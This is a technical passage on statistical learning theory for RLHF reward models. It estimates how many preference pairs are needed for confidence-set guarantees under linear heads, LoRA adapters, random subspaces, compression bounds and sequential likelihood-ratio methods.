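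For reward models, the best evidence of complete memorisation comes from training on real labels. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two human preference datasets, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community with 137,000. They trained 22.5 million added parameters and froze the rest. They continued five runs for ten epochs, and concluded from the loss curves that the models had memorised every training pair. In their main experiment, which ran for three epochs, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 65% after the first epoch to 63% after the third for PRISM, and from 72% to 69% for Community.

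The language model developer Cohere saw a much larger drop. Its report *Command A* (2025) describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. The company therefore trained in two stages on different data, with a single epoch on the roughly 4 million samples in the first stage.

But ordinary training doesn't always lead to memorisation. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. HelpSteer2 contains about 8,700 comparisons on a seven-point scale. The table gives the model's accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5.

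| Share of labels replaced | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

With all labels random, even the training metrics barely improved over five epochs, which may be too few. In Song and Ye's experiments, small transformers took about 15 epochs to fit random labels that used less than 2% of their capacity, and longer when the labels used more. A lack of capacity can't explain the result, since 8,700 seven-way labels amount to only about 24,000 bits. Song and Ye also found that models with enough capacity to memorise a modular arithmetic dataset often learned the general rule first.

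Whether a function belongs to the confidence set doesn't depend on whether the optimiser would ever find it, so failure to memorise in five epochs doesn't make the set any smaller. The optimiser's bias towards general rules does help the trained model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept most of their accuracy with 30% of the preference labels flipped.

### Can uniform convergence explain the accuracy?

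A uniform convergence bound applies to the largest gap between training error and test error over a whole class of functions. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that such a bound can stay loose even when the class contains only the functions that training produces on typical datasets, all with very low test error.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on n examples. Each input has a signal part that reveals its class, y = 1 or −1, and a noise part with D random coordinates, where D is much larger than n. Starting from zero weights, the learner adds up one gradient step for each example. Its scores are approximately as follows:

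- **New input:** 4y from the signal, plus a random error with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With D = 1,000n, that is about 1, so the classifier is wrong only about once in 25,000 inputs.
- **Training input:** 36y, because the weights contain a copy of this input's own noise, which adds 32y.
- **Training input with its noise reversed:** −28y, which is wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Whichever datasets it excludes, some classifier still gets every example wrong in a reversed dataset that remains. The bound on the gap is then almost 1, although that classifier's test error is almost zero.

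Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n, but the network misclassified every point in a dataset made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. They also computed norm-based bounds for five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits with a batch size of 1. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68.

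Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits of their result. It concerns two-sided bounds, which also restrict how much worse a function can do on the training data than on new data. It also doesn't rule out that such bounds succeed when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the caveat about regularisation. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

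Recent work has not made the classical bounds informative. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls them vacuous at practical scale and calculates the expected generalization gap from the influence of training examples on their own predictions. Algorithmic stability, an older alternative, measures how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. But *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that classical stability is often uninformative for models that fit their training data exactly, and that we should not expect a single mechanism to explain every case.

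The likelihood proof of closeness only limits how often a bad function fits the data well. Because this bound is one-sided, Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem doesn't refute the proof. The difficulty is that a confidence set must also contain the true function. In the linear example, a set containing only the functions that training produces would leave it out, because the true rule gives the noise no weight, while the noise weights of every typical trained classifier have length about √(32n), or about 180 for n = 1,000.

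### An accurate model in a wide set

A developer can check the trained reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, but the confidence set requires every reward that fits almost as well to be accurate too. That is false for a class that can memorise the training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues' model for PRISM is right on 63% of unseen pairs, but the same class could contain a function with the same rewards on the training pairs and the opposite preferences on the unseen ones, which would be right on 37%.

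A developer could look for such a function by adding 10,000 fresh pairs with reversed labels to the training data and training a model until it fits both the original and the reversed pairs. If the model's log-likelihood on the original pairs is within ζ of the maximum, the model belongs to the confidence set, and comparing it with the ordinary model gives a lower bound on the set's diameter for the fresh pairs.

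Even a set of individually accurate models can have a large diameter. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a classifier trained on the reversed dataset scores the reversed inputs 36y, while the original classifier scores them −28y. Each misclassifies only about one new input in 25,000, yet their scores differ by 64 on the reversed inputs, where the signal contributes only 4. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a related result, that the average error of ReLU networks fitted by least squares can fall at the best possible rate while their largest error at any input falls much more slowly.

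Large errors on rare inputs matter for reward models because reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores. If the reward model overrates a response that almost never appears in the comparisons, training can make the policy produce it often. Held-out accuracy on the original pairs is a poor predictor of this.

The effect of the width also depends on how the learner uses the set. A single reward that memorises the data and reverses everything else is enough to make the cautious learner reject a good policy. Such a reward affects Wu and Sun's randomised learner only in proportion to its posterior probability. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies the similar question of how likely a randomly drawn network is to have low test loss given that its training loss is low. That probability can be high even when the worst network with the same training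 loss is wrong on every new input.

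## Does restricting fine-tuning make the term small enough?

If the bound is loose mostly because the class is large, the obvious remedy is a smaller class. With 26 million pairs, a linear head on a frozen network lowers the closeness bound to 0.01 or less, and the smallest low-rank adapters lower it to about 0.55. Adapters of a more typical size leave it above 50. None of these classes is small enough for the policy guarantee when reward differences can reach 5, and each restriction makes it less plausible that the class contains the true reward.

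### A linear head on frozen features

Suppose the developers freeze the whole transformer and train only the output head, so that the reward w·h is linear in fixed features h. Let S be the largest allowed length of w times the largest length of h, so that rewards lie between −S and S. Covering the ball of allowed weight vectors with smaller balls gives

log N(ε) ≤ d·log(1 + 2S/ε).

Zhan and colleagues state that the bracketing entropy grows at the same rate, but they don't give the constants. At the usual resolution of 1/(2n), the entropy is at most d·log(1 + 4Sn). For d = 4,096, S = 10 and n = 1,000,000 pairs, this bound is about 72,000 nats.

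The closeness bound falls below 1 at about 195,000 pairs. With 26 million pairs it is 0.0098, so the root-mean-square error in predicted preferences is at most 14 percentage points. If annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, the constant reward has a squared distance of 0.034 from the truth, so the theorem excludes it.

A linear head also can't memorise arbitrary labels on more than d pairs, so its confidence set excludes the function from the last section that fits millions of labels and reverses all other preferences.

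Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this class directly. Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood weights and Σ the average, over training pairs, of the outer product of each pair's feature difference with itself. When the pairs test every direction, their confidence set is the ellipsoid

√((w − ŵ)ᵀΣ(w − ŵ)) ≤ c·κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

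where c is an unspecified constant. It is narrow in directions that many pairs test and wide in the others. The lowest expected reward over an ellipsoid has a closed form, so the cautious learner can evaluate a policy without searching the set, which is hard for a general class. One detail needs correcting. The paper's lemma for pairs computes κ for reward differences up to S, although they can reach 2S. A later theorem in the same paper uses the wider range.

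Even for this small class, there is an example with four possible responses in which the policy chosen by taking ŵ as exact falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used. The cautious policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order √(d/n) on every problem with a given coverage, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on d. With c and the coverage factor both set to 1 and reward differences of up to 5, their upper bound requires about 370 million pairs to guarantee that the cautious policy's shortfall is at most 0.5.

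They fix the features to simplify the analysis, but acknowledge in a footnote that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons, could train the features too.

Some developers add features instead. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes two vectors from each of six layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, which gives 49,152 numbers per response. Five linear probes turn these into scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and the reward is their average. The probes have about 246,000 parameters, or 2.7 million nats at 16 bits, and would need 8.2 million pairs, but the developers trained them on 9,400. The probes learn to predict scores from two other language models rather than preferences, so the likelihood theorem doesn't apply directly, but the count shows how quickly a linear class grows with its features.

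### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained matrix W and adds a trainable product to it:

W′ = W + AB.

If W is d × k, then A is d × ρ and B is ρ × k, where the rank ρ is small, for example 16. Together A and B contain ρ(d + k) numbers. As with the key and query matrices of an attention head, the symmetry of the product makes ρ² of them redundant, so the update has ρ(d + k − ρ) degrees of freedom. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16 has 130,816 degrees of freedom in its update, or 0.8% of the number of entries in the matrix.

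Truong's rank theorem applies directly to AB, because adding the fixed matrix W shifts every function in the class by the same amount and so leaves the covering number unchanged. The entropy of one adapted matrix is therefore at most ρ(d + k − ρ) times the theorem's logarithm, which now contains the cap on the update's spectral norm.

Llama-3, a family of open language models, has seven matrices per layer that developers usually adapt. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the query and output matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, the key and value matrices are 4,096 × 1,024, and the three feedforward matrices are 4,096 × 14,336. The rows and columns of all seven add up to 81,920 per layer, so the 32 layers need 2.6 million parameters for each unit of rank. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure, about 3 million, as the minimum for this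 model.

At rank 16, the adapters have 42 million parameters. The 16-bit count gives 465 million nats, and the closeness bound falls below 1 only after 1.4 billion pairs. Removing the redundant parameters lowers that number by about 0.1%. Rank-1 adapters on only the query and value matrices have 426,000 parameters, which gives 4.7 million nats and requires 14 million pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2's 26 million pairs are enough for these adapters, but not for rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices, which require 87 million.

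Adapters of ordinary size can still memorise. Verhoeven and colleagues saw complete memorisation in runs that trained only 22.5 million added parameters. If adapter weights store labels at the rate that Song and Ye measured for whole networks, the rank-16 adapters could hold about 33 million labels, more than the Skywork dataset contains. The confidence set would then be as wide as it is when all of the model's weights are trained.

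### What LoRA theorems assume

Recent theorems confirm that the error depends on the adapter's size rather than the whole model's, but they cover simpler networks and have larger constants. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) bounds the excess loss of the best-fitting adapter by a constant times ρd·log n/n. The theorem covers a single adapted d × d matrix followed by a fixed function. It assumes that the true update has rank at most ρ and that the expected loss grows quadratically with distance from that update. Without the quadratic-growth assumption, the rate is √(ρd·log n/n).

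The constant includes a factor of 2¹⁵. With d = 4,096, ρ = 16 and every other factor equal to 1, the first term falls below 1 only after about 53 billion examples. With the 16-bit count for the same matrix, the closeness bound falls below 1 after 4.4 million pairs. The paper also claims a matching lower bound of order ρd/n for any estimator, even when the true update has a lower rank than ρ. This contradicts its later theorem, in which the error bound for a suitably regularised estimator depends on the true rank instead of ρ.

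*Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant that freezes one of the two factors at random values and trains the other. Its bound on the gap between training and test loss holds for every adapter in the class at once, as a confidence set requires. It assumes feedforward networks instead of transformers, a cap on the trainable weights, and a loss between 0 and 1. The bound is informative only when the number of examples per trainable parameter exceeds 576 times a factor that grows with depth and with the logarithm of the weight sizes. By comparison, the 16-bit count requires 33 pairs per parameter.

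*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a more optimistic maximum rank of about 32 for 52,000 examples. That calculation uses the dimensions of one matrix, but a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters can have up to 224 adapted matrices.

### Random subspaces and intrinsic dimension

LoRA can't go below rank one per matrix. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used a class that can be as small as the developer likes. They trained a short vector and used a fixed random linear map to turn it into a change to all the model's weights. For a 1,000-dimensional vector, storing that map as an ordinary matrix would take 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-Large, which has a few hundred million parameters, so they used a structured random transform instead.

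"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest number of trained parameters that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, it was 207 on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset with 3,700 examples, and 774 on QQP, a dataset of 363,000 question pairs. Both tasks have two possible labels, so the closeness bound applies to them as it does to preferences. At 16 bits per dimension, the bound stops being vacuous at 26,000 examples for QQP, which has 14 times as many. For MRPC it would take 6,900 examples, more than the dataset has, so the bound is still vacuous there even though the class is smaller.

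Larger pretrained models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions, so the entropy of this class can fall as the network grows.

Later measurements vary much more:

- *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) puts the dimension at 8,000 to 16,000 for SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For summarising news articles it was 17 to 67 million, and on one metric even half as many dimensions as the model has parameters fell short.
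- Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied the number of LoRA parameters in a 4-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics problems. It needed 1.5 million when the training solutions were executable programs and 5.2 billion when they gave only the answer. The second figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank adapter has two factors for each matrix.
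- Morris and colleagues trained just 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and reached 91% on similar problems. The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88% in another, so the gain is somewhere between 4 and 15 points. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached 83%, and worked best with at least a million.

A million parameters at 16 bits would need 33 million pairs. It isn't clear that reward models need so many parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training takes more capacity than reinforcement learning because the model has to absorb every token of a worked solution, while a reward carries only about one bit per attempt. A preference label also carries at most one bit. But these measurements come from classification, summarisation and mathematics, so they don't establish the dimension needed for preference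 data.

The next table uses the 16-bit count for each class. For the linear head, the count gives about half the entropy of the cover used earlier. The last column assumes C = 1, reward differences of up to 5 and an allowed shortfall of 0.5, as before.

| Trainable part | Parameters | Pairs for a closeness bound below 1 | Closeness bound with 26 million pairs | Pairs for the policy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
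| Random subspace, at the dimension measured for QQP | 774 | 26,000 | 0.001 | 120 million |
| Linear head | 4,096 | 140,000 | 0.005 | 660 million |
| Five probes on 49,152 features | 246,000 | 8.2 million | 0.31 | 39 billion |
| Rank 1, query and value matrices | 426,000 | 14 million | 0.55 | 68 billion |
| Rank 1, all seven matrices | 2.6 million | 87 million | 3.4 | 420 billion |
| Rank 16, all seven matrices | 42 million | 1.4 billion | 54 | 6.7 trillion |

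### When the true reward is outside the class

All these figures depend on realizability, which becomes less plausible as the class shrinks. Frozen features may omit something annotators care about, and no choice of w can restore it. A subspace at the intrinsic dimension is only known to reach 90% of the full score. If full training predicts 75% of preferences correctly, 90% of that is 67.5%, which loses 30% of the improvement over guessing.

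We can adjust the theorem to account for this error. The containment proof compares the upper functions with the true probabilities and doesn't assume that r* belongs to the class. The log-likelihood of r* is therefore less than ζ below that of r̂ even if r* is outside the class. Let r₀ be the function in the class with the lowest expected log-loss, and let K be its expected excess log-loss over r*, in nats per pair. On n pairs, the log-likelihood of r₀ is about nK below that of r*, so r₀ belongs to the confidence set if we raise the threshold to about ζ + nK.

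The closeness proof picks up the same gap twice, once from the higher threshold and once because r̂ may now fit worse than r*. Ignoring random fluctuations in the gap, every member of the larger set satisfies

H̄²(p_r, p*) ≤ 3ζ/n + 2K.

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Arunan J finds a similar floor when an adapter's rank is too low. This floor equals half the sum of the squared singular values that the adapter leaves out.

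If r₀ has a root-mean-square error of e in reward differences, K is at most e²/8. An approximation within 0.01 everywhere then adds at most about 1,300 nats for 26 million pairs, compared with 520,000 under the earlier rule of adding 2ε per pair. The new bound is smaller because gains and losses on individual labels mostly cancel. But larger errors dominate the threshold. With e = 0.5, the approximation can add 810,000 nats, almost ten times the entropy of the linear head.

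Held-out losses give a lower limit on K, because the expected loss of r* is no higher than that of any trained model. If the best linear head's expected loss is 0.02 nats per pair higher than a fully trained model's, then K is at least 0.02 and the floor 2K is at least 0.04. When annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, a floor of 0.04 is already too high for the theorem to exclude the constant reward, however many pairs the developers collect.

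The policy guarantee weakens more, because FREEHAND can do without data on the learned policy's responses only when r* is in the set. If the set contains r₀ but not r*, r₀ must also be accurate on the responses that the learned policy produces. An r₀ within ε of r* on every response adds at most 2ε to the shortfall. An r₀ that is accurate only on average over the training pairs gives no such limit, since the learned policy may favour the responses that r₀ overrates.

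### The backbone and the pairs

The proof also requires a class that doesn't depend on the labels. A frozen network satisfies this if its developers trained it on other data. The training data may even include the same prompts and responses, since the containment proof averages only over the labels.

ProbeRM breaks this condition. Wang and colleagues first adapted the network with LoRA on 95,017 preference pairs, then froze it and trained the probes on 9,400 of the same pairs. The frozen features therefore reflect those pairs' labels. A confidence set for the probes that reused these labels would have to count every network the first stage could have produced, so it would include the full entropy of the adapters. Fitting the probes on pairs held back from the first stage would avoid this.

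Reusing the same pairs to choose among a few pretrained networks adds little entropy. If the developers try M networks and keep the best, the class is the union of M smaller ones, and the entropy rises by at most log M, which is 2.3 nats for ten networks.

### Small updates with large effects

Freezing most of the weights reduces the number of parameters but not the amplification between layers, because the frozen weights still process every change the adapters make. If each layer amplifies changes fivefold, as found earlier for the architecture of Sakai and Imaizumi, the worst-case calculation for a first-layer update of size 0.001 in a 32-layer network allows the reward to change by about 10¹⁹ times the length of w. That is far beyond the range of rewards the network can produce, so capping the update's size doesn't guarantee that the new reward stays near the old one.

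The 16-bit count doesn't depend on how sensitive the model's output is to its weights, but a cover of real-valued weights has to be finer when the output is more sensitive. If adapters added about 50 nats per parameter to the log covering number, as full matrices did in that architecture, rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices would require 64 million pairs instead of 14 million.

Sensitivity also varies greatly between weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes how training aimed at a few unusually large weights amplified the gradients until training collapsed. Training individual weights chosen at random is ineffective because they capture so little of the subspace in which fine-tuning operates, on average only 0.0006% for 8,192 weights in a model with 1.28 billion parameters. Low-rank updates span that subspace with far fewer parameters,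 so two classes with the same entropy can have very different approximation errors.

### How much accuracy does restriction cost?

*Less is Enough* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for reward models, testing both LoRA and a trained head on a frozen network. LoRA consistently improved performance more across RewardBench's subsets, which the paper attributes to the head's limited capacity to adapt the model.

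ProbeRM shows that linear probes can perform well once the features suit the task. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68% on four preference benchmarks. On one of them, a set of educational comparisons, it scored 64%, while competing models of similar size scored 57% or less. But its features came from a network that LoRA had adapted to preferences, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would perform on a pretrained network without fine-tuning.

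*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a related task, classifying whether prompts are safe. With a head that outputs a single score, as in a reward model, LoRA reached a balanced accuracy of 78.0% and full fine-tuning 80.8%. The gap was 0.7 points at the smallest of four training budgets and close to 3 points at the two largest. An approximation error would produce this pattern, because more data improve both methods' parameter estimates but can't add functions to LoRA's smaller class.

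## Can the set be built without counting the whole class?

The set can be built without counting the whole class if it only has to contain the true reward. A developer can replace the entropy of the class with the measured score of a single predictor plus an allowance of log(1/δ). At δ = 5%, this allowance is 3 nats for a transformer of any size. Proving that every member of the set is accurate still requires a limit on capacity, except for reward functions with a short description.

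### Weighting the candidates in advance

The union bound gives every candidate the same share of the failure probability. Suppose we instead give each reward function r its own weight π(r), fixed before anyone sees the labels, with all the weights summing to at most 1. The likelihood of any fixed r relative to the truth averages 1, so by Markov's inequality this ratio reaches 1/(π(r)δ) with probability at most π(r)δ. Adding these probabilities over all r gives at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every r with a positive weight satisfies

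ℓ(r) − ℓ(r*) < log(1/π(r)) + log(1/δ),

which is the same as

ℓ(r*) > max over r of [ℓ(r) + log π(r)] − log(1/δ).

The confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is at least the right-hand side. With M equal weights, this is the earlier set with ζ = log(M/δ). With unequal weights, the penalty is log(1/π(r)) for a single function r that fits well, no matter how many other functions there are.

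Only a small family of compressed models needs weights. The true reward can lie outside that family, and the candidates can be every transformer with a given architecture or every possible reward function.

Code lengths provide convenient weights. If each function has a binary code and no code is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codes is at most 1. A function with a b-bit code can then have weight 2^(−b), whose negative natural log is 0.693b nats. The code can treat a pretrained network as given if the network's developers trained it without these labels. An update in a 774-dimensional random subspace, at 16 bits per number, then takes 12,384 bits, or 8,600 nats. Encoding every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision would take 89 billion nats.

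Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, place this set in a wider family. They replace the maximum with the logarithm of the sum of π(r)·e^(ℓ(r)) over all r. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, so the new set is never larger than the old one. In Bayesian terms, a function with positive prior probability is in the set if its posterior probability is at least δ times its prior probability. The guarantee holds whether or not anyone believes the prior, as long as it is fixed before the labels are seen.

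Nobody can compute the exact sum for a transformer, but a lower bound is enough. For any distribution ρ over reward functions, even one chosen after seeing the data, the logarithm of the sum is at least

(average of ℓ(r) under ρ) − KL(ρ‖π),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Statisticians call guarantees of this form PAC-Bayes bounds. If many neighbouring settings of the weights fit about equally well, ρ can spread over all of them, which costs fewer nats than specifying one setting precisely.

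### What compression has achieved for language models

The best-known results of this kind concern next-token prediction. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound a model's expected loss by

(training loss) + Δ·√([log(1/π) + log(1/δ)]/(2m)),

where m is the number of independent documents and Δ is the range of the loss. Log-loss has no upper limit, so they mix the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, which gives it one.

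To get short codes, they trained versions of the language model GPT-2 from random initial weights with a method called SubLoRA. It adds low-rank matrices to the initial weights and generates their entries from one short vector through a fixed random projection. They then rounded the vector to 11 or 17 levels and compressed it. For the 124-million-parameter model, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model's validation loss was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 had a validation loss of 4.35 bits, but its code was so long that the bound was 70.76 bits.

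Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so their proof uses each token's expected loss given the text before it. With far more data points, the bound allows longer codes, so the models need less compression. For the LLaMA2 models, they used existing public versions with about 2 bits per weight and evaluated them on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

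| Model | Data points | Compression | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | Documents | SubLoRA | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 849 million | Documents | SubLoRA | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Tokens | Rounding after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Tokens | Rounding after training | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Tokens | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
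| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Tokens | 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These compressed models write good text, unlike the SubLoRA versions. The bound also reflects more than simple word statistics, since the best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from only the last few tokens, was 10.5 bits. But the token-level bound covers only new continuations of contexts from the evaluated text. It also gets worse as the models grow in both families, because the longer code outweighs the better fit.

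### One label per pair

Preference data are a much harder case. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model has a code of about 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits for each of its 1.2 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter reward model at 2 bits per weight has 16 billion bits, or 615 bits for each of the 26 million labels behind Skywork-Reward-V2. Two 500-token responses supply a thousand tokens for next-token prediction, but only one label when an annotator chooses between them.

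A preference label also leaves less room for improvement than a token. Random guessing uses about 15 bits per token, and a good language model saves most of them. For a preference label, random guessing uses only 1 bit, and noise limits the saving. If annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, even the true reward needs 0.811 bits per label, so it saves only 0.189 bits per label, or 4.9 million bits over 26 million labels. A compressed reward model therefore can't score higher than the constant reward unless its code is shorter than 4.9 million bits, which is about 307,000 parameters at 16 bits each. The rank-1 adapters on the query and value matrices have 426,000 parameters, so they would have to use fewer than 11.5 bits per parameter.

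Lotfi and colleagues report the experiment most like reward modelling in an appendix of the document-level paper. They fine-tuned GPT-2 in a 30,000-dimensional subspace on two datasets with one binary label per example. The bound on the error rate was 35.27% for QQP, a dataset of question pairs, and 38.89% for CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or not. When they started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, both bounds were above 50%.

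However, comparing the QQP and CoLA bounds with a coin flip makes them look better than they are. About 37% of QQP's pairs are duplicates and about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so always giving the more common answer is wrong about 37% of the time on QQP and 30% on CoLA. The QQP bound is barely lower than that, and the CoLA bound is no lower. For preference pairs in random order, 50% is the right comparison because neither position is favoured.

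### Predicting each label before training on it

The other construction needs no weights or codes. Before the learner sees label i, a predictor trained only on the earlier pairs gives each outcome o a probability qᵢ(o). The running score is

Qₙ = Σᵢ log qᵢ(oᵢ).

Now compare the predictor with the truth through the ratio

Λₙ = Πᵢ qᵢ(oᵢ)/p*(oᵢ|zᵢ).

Given everything before label i, the next factor averages

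Σₒ p*(o|zᵢ)·qᵢ(o)/p*(o|zᵢ) = Σₒ qᵢ(o) = 1.

So Λ starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. A process with this property is a martingale. Suppose we stop watching when Λ first reaches 1/δ, or after n pairs if it never does. The average value at the moment of stopping is still 1, because the decision to stop can't use future labels. By Markov's inequality, the chance of having reached 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. The limit is the same for every n, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

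ℓ(r*) > Qₙ − log(1/δ) for all n at once.

The confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is at least Qₙ − log(1/δ). The proof makes no assumption about the predictor, which can be an ensemble, a network far larger than the candidates, or a model whose training the developers stopped early or changed halfway. A poor predictor makes the set larger but doesn't invalidate it. The learner may also choose each pair based on earlier labels.

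Developers who train for a single epoch, as Wang and colleagues did for WorldPM, can get this score by adding up the losses they already compute on each batch before the update, as long as no pair appears twice and the starting model hasn't seen the labels.

In *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025) trace the argument to Ville in 1939, Wald in 1945 and Robbins in 1970, and note that it is sometimes called the no-hypercompression inequality. Any predictor defines a code for the labels, and the chance that this code is at least k bits shorter than the code based on the true probabilities is at most 2^(−k). The prior-weighted set uses the same fact, because Kirschner and colleagues show that if the predictor averages over the Bayesian posterior at every step, its running score is exactly the logarithm of the prior-weighted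 sum.

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) also gives a version that needs only one training run. It fits a model r̂₁ to half the data and keeps every r whose log-likelihood on the other half is no more than log(1/δ) below r̂₁'s. That margin doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but r̂₁ is evaluated on labels it wasn't fitted to, so its estimation error widens the set. For the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian, the set's squared radius is about four times that of the classical set. Swapping the halves and averaging the two likelihood ratios makes the result depend less on the particular split and keeps the guarantee.

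In the sequential version, the predictor's early mistakes stay in the score permanently. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) reduces the damage by giving less weight to observations that the current estimate is likely to predict badly. The set remains valid because the learner chooses each weight before seeing the outcome and applies it to the predictor and the candidates alike. In the paper's simulations of repeated decisions, these sets led to better choices than other sets with a guarantee, and did about as well as sets with hand-tuned widths.

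Deep networks can serve as predictors too. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) uses ensembles of image networks and diffusion models to build such sets for medical scans. The unknown in that problem is an image, and we can check whether an image belongs to the set by evaluating its likelihood once. With a reward model, the unknown is a function that also has values on responses nobody has compared.

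### The one-parameter example again

For the reward θ·φ, again with 1,000 pairs whose features differ by 1 and labels that split 500 to 500, a simple predictor is Laplace's rule. If annotators have chosen the response with the higher feature k times in t pairs, the rule predicts that they will do so next time with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2). Its running score is −696.4, whatever the order of the labels, while the best fit has a log-likelihood of −693.1. The set therefore extends 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2 nats below the best fit and contains the values of θ between −0.22 and 0.22.

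A uniform prior on [−1, 1] gives a slightly lower threshold of 5.5, because the average likelihood under that prior is 2.5 nats below the maximum. Covering the whole class gave a threshold of 11.6, partly because it counts 2,000 neighbouring functions as separate chances to fit well by luck.

| Method, at δ = 5% | Threshold below the best fit, in nats | Range of θ | Valid at every n |
|---|---|---|---|
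| Classical large-sample theory | 1.9 | ±0.12 | No |
| Uniform prior | 5.5 | ±0.21 | Yes |
| Running prediction, Laplace's rule | 6.2 | ±0.22 | Yes |
| Cover of the class | 11.6 | ±0.30 | No |
| Lee and colleagues' formula | 12.0 | ±0.31 | Yes |
| Regret formula of Kirschner and colleagues | 65 | ±0.73 | Yes |

With split data, the interval's width depends on how far apart the estimates from the two halves are. In this example, the interval typically extends about 0.25 on either side of the evaluation half's estimate.

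The last two rows are general formulas for logistic regression. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, start from a uniform prior over the allowed weights. If S caps the length of the weight vector, feature differences have length at most 1, and G is the steepest slope of the log-likelihood, their threshold is

log(1/δ) + the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of [P·log(1/c) + 2SGc].

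Shrinking the set of allowed weights towards the best fit by a factor c leaves a fraction c^P of its volume, which gives the P·log(1/c) term. Every point in the shrunken set is within 2Sc of the best fit, so its log-likelihood is at most 2SGc below the best fit's. The threshold depends on S only through a logarithm, whereas earlier thresholds for logistic regression grew in proportion to S or faster.

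For a linear head with 4,096 weights, rewards between −10 and 10, and 26 million pairs, the formula gives 65,000 nats, compared with 85,000 from the cover. The formula's value still grows as P·log n. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues base their set for linear rewards on a threshold of this kind. The factor κ appears when they enclose the set in an ellipsoid that is easier to compute with.

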